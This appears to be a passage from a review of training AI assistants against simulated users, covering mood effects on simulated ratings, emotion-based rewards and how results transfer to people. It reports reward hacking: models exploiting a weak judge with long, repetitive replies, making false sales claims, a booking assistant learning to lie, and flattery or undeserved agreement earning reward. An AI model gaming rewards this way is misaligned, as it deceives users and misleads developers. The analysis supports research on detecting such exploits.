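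The link between false claims and the audience's preferences is also uneven. Under the method that produced that 57% rise, Qwen won almost no more customers than before training. Llama became more popular on social media while its posts became more accurate. A model could evidently please the simulated audience without making more false claims, and some of the rise in false claims may be a side effect of training rather than an exploit.

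Where falsehoods did help, it was probably because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and had no product description to check them against. Real shoppers often have the same problem, and people in a follow-up test also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches. The study didn't examine mood or question order, but it shows that training can have bad effects even when the developer hasn't written a weakness into the simulated users.

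Training can also teach a model to exploit weaknesses in its judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers tried to train a model to talk more like a person, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scoring the results. The trained model raised its score with very long replies, needless repetition of details, pointless questions, several alternative replies in brackets, and word-for-word copies of recent messages. The researchers blocked some of these tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, which led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers had not used in training.

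This pattern fits the experiments on emotional text, in which small models overreacted most. It also suggests an easy check. If a behaviour raises the training judge's score much more than a stronger judge's, it is probably an exploit of the training judge. A behaviour that raises both scores by similar amounts may still be an exploit, because two judges can share a weakness.

A policy is also likely to exploit simulated users' tendency to agree. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often go along with an assistant's mistakes, so a policy can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task. Neither this warning nor the list of tricks is directly about mood, but they make it more plausible that a policy would find an exaggerated mood effect if a simulator had one. No known experiment has shown a policy doing so without help from the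 simulator's instructions.

### When the emotion score is the reward

Some systems use the simulated user's mood as the reward, so the policy doesn't have to discover a link between the two. RLVER, by Wang and colleagues at Tencent, trains an assistant to comfort people in this way. Its simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V3, has a personality, a detailed account of what went wrong, a wish it must not state openly, and an emotion score from 0 to 100.

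After each reply from the assistant, the simulated user

1. works out what the assistant was trying to express;
2. decides whether the reply fits its hidden wish;
3. describes its thoughts and feelings about the reply;
4. changes its emotion score by between −10 and +10;
5. writes its next message in a tone that fits the new score.

The conversation ends early if the score falls to the bottom of the scale. It also ends early if the score reaches 100, in which case the user says thank you and goodbye. The reward is the last score divided by 100.

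Using the last score may sound as if only the end of the conversation counts, but each score is the previous one plus a change. Apart from the limits at 0 and 100,

last score = starting score + sum of all the changes.

If a user starts at 40 and the changes are +8, −3 and +5, the last score is 50 and the reward is 0.5. The order of the changes doesn't affect the sum, so a kind remark in the first reply counts as much as one in the last reply that raises the score by the same amount. People rating chatbots, however, seem to give later replies more weight.

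#### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. They compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm, and tried each with and without asking the model to think before replying. PPO with thinking performed best.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% |
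| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Score on a mathematics test | 77.8 | 76.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, scored 82.4 on the same emotional test. The policy's improvement is impressive, but DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. Testing on new scenarios can show that the policy hasn't merely memorised conversations, but not whether it has learned to comfort people or only to do well with this simulated user.

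The users' hidden wishes add to this doubt. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants the assistant to agree that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 the user wants sincere praise for what they did. A policy that agreed and praised would do well in these scenarios even when the user deserved neither. During training, praise and deeper expressions of empathy became more common, while advice remained rare. The researchers read this as a shift from shallow solutions to real empathy, but a policy trained on users who like praise would also change in this way.

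#### Reward hacking

Wang and colleagues argue that RLVER resists reward hacking, or learning an exploit, because each change in the score comes with a written explanation and the simulated users have different goals. They therefore call the rewards verifiable. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check the answer. A reader of RLVER's explanations can check that they lead to the scores, but no outside fact shows whether a real user would have felt that way.

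Their main evidence is that the best model at first wrote shorter replies than the version trained without thinking, and its replies grew longer only after its scores had risen. This counts against the idea that it succeeded by writing more, but doesn't rule out other exploits, such as undeserved agreement. The researchers also report that models trained without thinking tended to settle on safe, generic phrases such as "I'm here for you", which suggests that the simulated users gave some credit for them.

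Another experiment made the simulated user harder to please. The standard version's emotion score rose after 52% of the assistant's approaches, and this version could respond well to general encouragement that missed its hidden wish. The stricter version revealed less about its feelings, and its score rose after 33% of approaches.

| Trained with | Tested on the standard user | Tested on the stricter user |
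|---|---|---|
| Standard user, thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter user, thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user, no thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter user, no thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the easier user worked better on both tests, probably because a weak model almost never pleased the stricter user and so rarely had a success to learn from. Developers who want to remove a simulator's generosity face a trade-off, because some of it helps training get started.

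### Credit for individual replies

RLVER's reward covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply helped. *MICA* (2026), which presents another training method for emotional support, explains why this is hard to fix. Training methods usually judge a reply by comparing it with other replies to the same message. But in an emotional conversation, the assistant's earlier replies change the user's state, so no two conversations are the same after the first turn.

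*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the simulated user's own scores for negative emotion and trust, each from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Max plays the user. The 2,222 scenarios cover comforting a user, refusing an unreasonable demand, making up for a mistake and getting to know a stranger. Each scenario specifies a starting state, a realistic good ending and a bad one. The final reward measures how far the user has moved from the start towards either ending, averaged over the two scores, and ranges from −1 to +1. A user who begins very upset therefore doesn't lower the reward for that reason alone.

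For each reply, the researchers also calculate

*r* = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in trust / 100).

They add this to GRPO's advantage for the conversation, after subtracting the average for all the replies in it:

advantage of a reply = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (*r* − average *r*).

In an invented conversation, three replies have *r* values of 0.05, 0 and −0.02. The average is 0.01, so the added terms are +0.60, −0.15 and −0.45. If the conversation's advantage is 0.5, the replies get advantages of 1.10, 0.35 and 0.05. The added terms always sum to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the conversation's total credit.

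The change raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 100 is the good ending. Without the extra term for each reply, the score reached only −4.9, and with the term but without subtracting the average, it reached +10.0.

Scoring each turn would also make a mood exploit easier to learn. A single reward for the whole conversation spreads the credit for a cheering remark across every reply, whereas a score after each turn credits the remark at once. This is an inference from the method; Zhu and colleagues did not look for such exploits.

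They did test the trained models on a second simulated user, played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Model | Gain with the simulator used in training | Gain with the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 | 13.1 |

The smaller model kept most of its gain, but the larger one lost almost half. The smaller model's scores dropped most in the scenarios about comforting users and meeting strangers, which depend heavily on how warm a reply seems. Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to Qwen3-Max's preferences about warmth. The comparison can't detect preferences that both simulators share but people don't.

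In one published example, a customer demands a refund after the deadline. The trained model still refuses, but it offers credit for the time the customer couldn't use the product and offers to request a fix for the missing feature. The customer calms down and the reward is positive. Zhu and colleagues describe the offer as consistent with the company's policy, but the reward depends only on the customer's emotion and trust, not on whether the assistant can deliver what it promises. The booking assistant in the 2024 experiments learned to lie under a similar setup.

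#### Rewarding the next emotion

In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) reward LUSTER, an assistant for tasks such as bookings, according to the emotion a simulated user shows right after each reply. At each turn, LUSTER produces several possible replies, and the simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. The algorithm then rescales these values as GRPO rescales the rewards of whole conversations. If one reply leads to satisfaction and two lead to neutrality, their rewards are about +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

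All the replies follow the same conversation, so they share any mood that the assistant created earlier, and its effect on their rewards largely cancels out. But if the user is so cheerful that every reply earns +1, the method discards that turn because the rewards don't vary. The assistant therefore learns only from turns where the user's mood allows different reactions. It can also still be rewarded for a reply that pleases the user without helping, although a second reward for completing the task limits this.

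### Mood rules in the prompts

These systems record a mood after every turn, but they offer little evidence about how mood affects simulated ratings because their developers decided in advance how mood would matter.

RLVER uses the same number for the simulated user's mood and its rating, so it makes no sense to ask how strongly one affects the other. RLVER also prompts the simulated user to consider its current emotion when judging the next reply, so a gloomy simulated user that reacted coldly to a good reply would be following instructions.

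Zhu and colleagues give more exact rules. When negative emotion is above 60, the simulated user must write sharper messages and give less credit for vague kindness, so that only concrete help calms it. When trust is below 20, its messages can be short and cold, and its tone must harden if trust doesn't improve within two or three turns. Scores must normally change by no more than 8 points per turn, and a single kind sentence must not cause a large change. Some of these rules may describe real users well, particularly users who are angry with the assistant itself. But they are still assumptions, and finding these behaviours in the simulated user would show only how faithfully Qwen3-Max follows its prompt.

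Rules like these can also shape the policy in ways that look spontaneous. The untrained Qwen3-8B's replies grew longer over a conversation, from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth. After training, its replies were longest in the third turn and then became shorter. Zhu and colleagues stress that the reward contained no explicit target for length. However, the simulated user's prompt includes an instruction to penalise overlong replies, and this penalty affects the reward through the emotion and trust scores, so the policy may have learned to write shorter replies from that rule.

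The same prompt reduces the credit for a strategy after its second or third use, which should discourage a policy from repeating one compliment. This reduction guards only against exploits that the developers thought of. In the invented model, it corresponds to choosing a value of *b* by hand, and a wrong guess affects training just as an error in the underlying language model would.

When the user's feelings aren't the point of the task, developers can leave them out of the reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) generates customer-service tasks in which a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. The assistant earns credit for each change that brings the database closer to that state and loses some for breaking a company rule. Mood could still affect training indirectly, because the simulated customer writes the requests and signals when it is satisfied. A customer that gave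 up early would leave the task unfinished.

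## Whether what is learned from simulated users carries over to people

An assistant that earns a high reward from a simulated user may have become more useful or may only have learned that simulator's quirks, so researchers have to test it with people. Suh and colleagues did so and found that the benefit to people depended on the kind of simulator. But we can learn little about mood from their experiment, because their simulated users gave no ratings.

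### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, varying only the simulated user and keeping the judges, scoring instructions and algorithm the same. In the main comparison, all the simulators were based on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

The first test of the assistants used WildBench, a set of 1,024 conversations with real users. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that were not used in training check it against a list of requirements.

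| Simulated user in training | Opening message | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | | | 51.1% |
| Basic role-playing simulator | Simulated | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| The same, with real openings | Real | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with real openings and personas | Real | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Real | 68.4% | 61.5% |

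The personas included an impatient user, a careless typist and one who asked for things the assistant couldn't do. All conversations in a GRPO group had the same persona, so a difficult user could not distort the comparison between them.

The human study used three of the assistants: the untrained one, one trained with the basic role-playing simulator and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each of the 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two assistants replied to each message, with their replies shown side by side. The participant chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns.

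| Comparison | Win rate in the human study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator over no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked its replies no better than the untrained assistant's. Participants often found its writing thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the other trained assistant as more personal and more aware of context, although some found its replies too long or too literary.

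A win rate can be converted to a rough effect size. If people's ratings of the two replies varied independently and followed a normal distribution, then

win rate = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 58.1% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.29, a modest but useful improvement.

The human comparison doesn't show how much of this came from fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator's conversations began with real users' messages, while the basic role-playing simulator generated its own. Real openings alone improved the WildBench results. Fine-tuning probably helped too, since the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60% of WildBench comparisons against the one trained with real openings and role-played follow-ups. But no participants tried that assistant or the one trained with personas.

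The choice of writing tasks may also have enlarged the difference. On WildBench, the gap between the two trained assistants was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding.

Making the simulator larger helped only when it was fine-tuned. With role-playing simulators built on Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons, not clearly different from 61.3% with the older model. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, they won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but not more like a user. *OdysSim* (2026) supports this with a different test, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic simulated customers, while a model with about 8 billion parameters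 trained to imitate people nearly matched real customers in how it reacted. The results on simulator size come from automated tests, so nobody knows whether people would notice the improvement.

Some of these gains may not require a simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant to write single replies to excerpts from real conversations. It satisfied 61.0% of WildBench items, close to the 61.5% for the best simulator-trained assistant in the main comparison. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies, and the single-reply assistant did slightly worse in full simulated conversations.

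### Simulated messages and simulated ratings

The reward in this experiment came from the two separate judges, which were told to consider whether a reply matched the user's intent, was useful and was clear. The results therefore concern the effect of realistic messages, not of simulated ratings. Suh and colleagues also did not vary the simulated users' mood.

Their human test would also have missed most mood effects. Participants compared two replies to the same conversation, so anyone the assistant had cheered up earlier was equally cheerful when judging both. To detect ratings inflated by mood, an experiment would need participants to have a separate conversation with each assistant and give a rating at the end.

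### Testing with other simulators

Testing an assistant on simulators not used in its training is much cheaper than recruiting people. Suh and colleagues call this kind of test cross-simulator evaluation. The table shows average judge scores out of 100. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations with other assistants.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with basic role-playing simulator | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
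|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing simulator with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when tested only with the basic role-playing simulator. Tests with the fine-tuned simulators show differences between them, and rank the two that people also tried in the same order as people did. In a comparison with the assistant trained on real openings, the gap also widened as conversations got longer, probably because the fine-tuned simulator's later messages were harder to handle.

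The size of the gains measured with simulators is less trustworthy. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored 12 points above the untrained one when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but had no clear advantage with people. One possible reason is that training and testing used the same judges, so any habit those judges scored highly would raise the scores in every row of the table.

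A larger panel of simulated users does not remove the need to test on people. *MIMESIS* tested an assistant on nine simulated users but not on people, and warns that simulators from different companies may share biases.

### Shared and different preferences

*PRISM-X* compares what people and simulated users prefer in more detail. It invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person had four conversations on different subjects, including emotional wellbeing, and in each one talked to four versions of Llama at once without knowing which was which. One version was the ordinary model, another had a description of the user in its prompt, a third was trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and a fourth was trained to adapt to each person's own ratings.

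On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually trained version 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the jointly trained version 4.3 points above it. The version with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the ordinary model.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and their own account of their values. In one condition it ranked the transcripts of the person's real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those. In both conditions, the overall scores of the four versions correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or more, though a correlation across only four versions is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

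Predictions for individuals were much worse. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Source of ranking | Average *τ* with the person's ranking | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own numerical ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

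Even so, people and simulated users responded similarly to some features of the assistant's writing. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 15% higher odds of a first-place ranking, with no clear difference between the two groups. Each extra point on a ten-point flattery scale, scored by another language model, was associated with 18% higher odds among people, and the association among simulated users was not significantly different. These are only correlations, since flattery was not randomly assigned, but they suggest that a policy could please both groups by flattering them.

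Training on human ratings had already increased flattery slightly, with the trained versions scoring half a point higher on the flattery scale than the others. Each additional point on that scale was associated with human ratings about 2.25 points higher. If the relationship is causal, the extra flattery added roughly 1.1 points to the trained versions' ratings.

Position affected people and GPT-4o very differently. People ranked the last of four assistants best in 28.6% of trials, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it chose the first assistant in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. A policy normally can't control its position, so a developer who shuffles the order would mainly turn this bias into noise.

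People and simulated users also differed in how they responded to warmth. Assistants that acted like a friend did better with people, but not with simulated users that held their own conversations. When an assistant became more friend-like in one turn, people became slightly warmer in the next, and the assistant responded warmly in turn. Simulated users were warm from the start and showed no clear response to the assistant's warmth. A policy trained with them would get little practice at building rapport, whether to help users or to raise its ratings. These simulated users were GPT-4o with a simple persona, so newer or fine-tuned simulators may behave differently.

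### Reactions to disagreement

Xindi Huang's *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* compares how simulated and real users react when an assistant challenges or endorses something the user has claimed. It uses 1,777 WildChat conversations in which this happened. Several models wrote the next message in the user's place, and a language model counted how often the next messages disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

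| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude models wrote messages for only about 200 of the conversations, so the estimates of their differences are imprecise. The difference for real users in those conversations was also about 12 points.

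Sonnet and Opus pushed back far more often than real users did, but the assistant's stance affected them about as much as it affected real users, or perhaps more. Luna's overall rate of pushback was closer to the human rate, but stance had no effect on it. For training, the effect of stance matters more than the overall rate, because GRPO rewards a reply for doing better than other replies to the same user. Showing Luna examples of real reactions brought its overall rate closer to the human rate but did not make it respond to stance.

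Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When another model judged the user's claim to be wrong, real users pushed back 19% of the time if the assistant corrected them and 12% of the time if it agreed with them. For Luna, the figures were 21% and 58%, because it often disputed the claim it was supposed to hold. If pushback lowered the reward, training with people would favour agreeing with their mistakes. Training with Luna would favour correcting mistakes, so it might produce a more honest assistant in this respect, even though Luna is less realistic.

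The evidence is limited because users' claims and the assistant's stance were not randomly assigned, and the correct-or-incorrect comparison was exploratory. Luna also often restated its request when challenged. Counting some of these replies as pushback would shrink the gap between Luna and real users to between 5 and 8 points.

### Differences between groups of users

An assistant that works well with one group of people may do worse with another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 online-shopping tasks from τ-bench to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout, and a program checked whether it had completed each task.

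Changing only the simulated customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the success rate across all 115 shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

For the human comparison, the researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on five attempts with a simulated customer. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* |*h<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*|,

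where *h<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>i</sub>* are the success rates with people and simulated users at level *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of human conversations at that level.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
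| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant and grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant.

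Some of the calibration error comes from chance. A group of 40 people completing four tasks each gives about 27 conversations per level, so its calibration error would be about 7 points even if the simulator were perfect. Chance also affects which difficulty level a task is assigned to. If a simulated customer completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the task will be placed in the level labelled 0%. This may partly explain why Americans succeeded in 31% of the tasks at that level.

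Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A developer relying on simulation might therefore spend too much effort on the assistant's errors and too little on helping it deal with misunderstandings. The study did not involve satisfaction ratings, but if simulators represent some groups poorly even on tasks with a fixed answer, the mood effects they produce may also fit some groups better than others.

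### Exploits that carry over and exploits that don't

These comparisons suggest that people may or may not share a simulator's weaknesses. An exploit that works only on the simulator raises simulated ratings but leaves human ratings unchanged or lowers them. An exploit that works on both raises both sets of ratings, because people and simulated users are sensitive to the same thing. People can also be sensitive to things that affect their ratings but not simulated ones.

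| Assistant's behaviour | Effect on simulated users | Effect on people | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing more | Better ranking | Better ranking | Shared |
| Flattery | Better ranking | Better ranking | Shared |
| Appearing first among four | Much better ranking | Little effect | Simulator-only |
| Acting like a friend | Little effect | Better ranking | People-only |
| Agreeing with a mistaken claim | Much more pushback from Luna | Somewhat less pushback | People-only, compared with Luna |

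Chat models could plausibly share sensitivities with people because they learn from human writing and, usually, from human preferences. Computer vision offers a precedent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that images altered to mislead image-recognition models also misled people who saw them briefly. The paper cites earlier work in which an image designed to fool five models at once was more likely to fool a sixth. By analogy, an exploit that works on many simulators may be more likely to work on people. Testing across simulators would then remove many exploits that work only on simulators and leave those that also work on people. Conversations are very different from images, so the analogy is only a reason for caution.

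A mood exploit learned from simulated users may or may not carry over to people. It works only if the assistant improves the user's mood and the better mood raises the rating. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* did not warm to a friendly assistant as people did, which suggests that simulators may get the first step wrong. In people, mood usually has only a small effect on ratings, so an exploit learned from a simulator that exaggerates this effect would probably work well on the simulator but only slightly on people.

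### Why weak overall transfer can hide an exploit

A win rate combines the effects of everything the policy learned, so a win rate of 50.6% could hide exploits that were learned from role-playing simulators and also work on people. Suppose training makes an assistant's writing stiffer, which lowers its average human rating by 0.3 points, and also teaches it to cheer users up, which raises the rating by 0.3 points. The average stays the same, even though the exploit of cheering users up works on people. If the developer then switched to a more realistic simulator and the stiffness disappeared, the exploit would remain and human ratings would rise.

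A small exploit could also go undetected. Under the same assumptions, a habit that raised people's ratings by a *d* of 0.1 would produce a win rate of about 52.8%, well inside the interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. Human mood effects in large studies are about this size or smaller. An exploit aimed at a few susceptible users, like the one Williams and Carroll's policy learned, would be even harder to detect in an average.

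Particular behaviours learned from imperfect simulators can carry over to interactions with people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained with simulated users to find out what someone wants. It also helped human participants, even though the simulated users had only a crude rule for impatience and did not predict that people would answer fewer questions with the trained assistant. In El and Zou's experiments, people preferred sales pitches from a model trained on a simulated audience's choices. A harmful habit could carry over just as easily if people respond to it.

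Good overall transfer does not prove safety. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons, but some of those wins may reflect longer replies or a more flattering tone rather than better help.

No study found so far has trained an assistant on simulated users' ratings and then measured whether context or mood inflated the ratings people gave it. El and Zou trained on simulated choices and tested with people, but did not vary mood or context. Naous and colleagues used simulated ratings as the reward, but relied on automated marking. Suh and colleagues tested with people, but took the reward from separate judges.

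## How to test and correct a simulator's context effects

The surest way to learn whether a simulated user shows the same context effects as people is to run the same randomised experiment on both and compare the results. Developers usually make simpler checks, such as whether simulated ratings have the same average as human ones or correlate with them. A simulator can pass these checks even if mood or question order affects its ratings very differently from people's.

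### Why matching averages and correlations is not enough

Suppose people rate an assistant 7.1 on average after a neutral chat and 6.9 after an upsetting one, while simulated users rate it 7.4 and 6.6. If the groups are the same size, people and simulated users both average 7.0 overall, and the simulated average for each chat is off by only 0.3 points. But the upsetting chat lowers human ratings by 0.2 points and simulated ratings by 0.8. The simulated ratings are too high after the neutral chat and too low after the upsetting one, so the two errors add up to a 0.6-point error in the estimated effect of the upsetting chat.

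Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. A regression based on those labels was still off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Models have a similar problem with differences between groups when they simulate real surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer as respondents to an American survey and an international one. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well but made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers.

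Correlating simulated effects with human ones is a better check, but it ignores size. If three contexts shift human ratings by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points and simulated ratings by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1. Lin's concordance coefficient also penalises differences in size:

concordance = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two sets of effects) / (the value expected if the sets were unrelated).

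For these three contexts it is only 0.18.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted version of this measure. They reconstructed 12 published studies, including classic studies of anchoring and framing, and ran them on ten models with four kinds of persona. The best combination of model and persona scored 0.29. Some of the mismatch may come from the human benchmarks, because original studies often report inflated effects. For example, the framing effect was about 1.05 standardised units in the original study and 0.31 in a later meta-analysis.

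More detailed personas did not reliably help. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised its agreement with human results on judgement and thinking from 0.50 to 0.67, where 1 is full agreement, but lowered it on strategic games from 0.51 to 0.20. A developer who adjusts a persona until its anchoring effect is as large as that of humans could therefore make another effect less accurate.

### When more realistic answers give less accurate effects

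In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested directly whether simulators that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that paid for tree planting, all on scales from 0 to 100.

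GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then answered in place of each participant. Li and Ji measured realism as the average gap between a person's answer and the simulated one, and causal accuracy as the gap between the human and simulated effects of each message. For comparison, they fitted two standard statistical models to part of the human data.

| Method | Error in individual answers (points) | Error in effects (points) |
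|---|---|---|
| Models with a basic persona | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Models also shown six similar people's answers | 22.8–25.0 | Worse in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Models told to reason from values to behaviour | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |
| Statistical models | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

Showing the models real answers made their answers the most realistic but usually made the simulated effects less accurate. Claude's average error for the effects on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A developer who picked the prompt with the most realistic answers would not have picked the reasoning prompt, which gave the most accurate effects.

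Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). Two further experiments, with 20,785 people, showed no consistent relationship.

The correlation may be weak partly because each country had only about 80 people per condition on average, which made the estimates of the human effects noisy. That noise can't explain why errors grew so much when the models were given real answers. The comparison with the statistical models is less informative, because those models were fitted to data from people in every condition, including those who had received the messages.

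The models also linked attitudes to behaviour too closely. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The reasoning prompt raised the model's correlation to 0.75, even though it made its simulated effects more accurate overall. All three models were small, and none had further training on human answers. One exercise aimed to produce negative emotions about climate change itself, so the study provides little evidence about incidental mood.

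### A matched experiment

A test of context effects needs people and simulated users to rate the same conversations in the same randomly assigned contexts. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* is a partial precedent. In that 2025 experiment, 354 people worked with an AI model whose accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same after a supposed update. The second session was identical for everyone, so any average difference in behaviour between the groups in that session, beyond chance, came from the earlier one.

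The proposed experiment would vary three contexts.

| Context | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange before the rating | The assistant asks about a recent disappointment | The assistant asks about an ordinary journey |
| Question order | Overall rating first | A question about the assistant's mistakes first |
| Earlier score | The person copies down a film's score of 3 | The person copies down a film's score of 9 |

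It would run as follows.

1. The experimenters collect many unpublished conversations on different subjects. A few would not be enough, since a context might affect ratings of tax advice but not of recipes. Published ones might be in the simulator's training data.
2. They ask each participant about stable characteristics, including usual mood, before any of the contexts appears. The answers become the persona of a matching simulated user.
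3. They randomly assign each participant to one version of each context, which makes eight combinations.
4. The participant has the short exchange, copies down the film score, reads a conversation and rates the assistant from 1 to 10.
5. The simulated user receives the same material in the same order, including what the participant wrote about the disappointment or the journey. It gives its rating without seeing the participant's.
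6. The experimenters calculate each context effect separately for people and simulated users, then subtract.

Reading a conversation is less involving than having one, but it lets every participant rate the same conversation. If participants talked to the assistant themselves, a sad participant might write shorter messages and get worse replies, so the rating would reflect the replies as well as the mood. A later experiment could use live conversations to measure that combined effect.

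The simulated side also needs negative controls for user drift, a check for saturation, and some repeat runs with nothing changed. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), for example, Gemini answered a questionnaire as 1,144 personas, three times in a fixed order and then in a random order. Randomising the order raised average scores on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points. On yes-or-no questions, the three fixed-order runs never differed by more than 2.8 percentage points, which gave the researchers a standard for judging whether a shift was more than random variation.

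The result for each context is

difference = human effect − simulated effect,

with a standard error of

√(SE<sub>human</sub>² + SE<sub>simulated</sub>²).

In an invented example, 400 people and 400 simulated users take part in each mood condition. Human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and fall by 0.20 points after the disappointment. Simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and fall by 0.60 points. The standard errors are 0.141 and 0.057, so the difference is

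−0.20 − (−0.60) = 0.40 points,

with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.70. The simulator exaggerates the effect, by an amount that could be small or large.

The interval for the human effect in this example runs from −0.48 to 0.08, so the experiment has not established that mood affects people, but it has shown that the simulator reacts too strongly. Researchers often make the mistake of concluding that a model differs from people only because an effect is significant in the model and not in people. Testing whether they differ requires the interval for the difference between the two effects.

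### How many people the experiment needs

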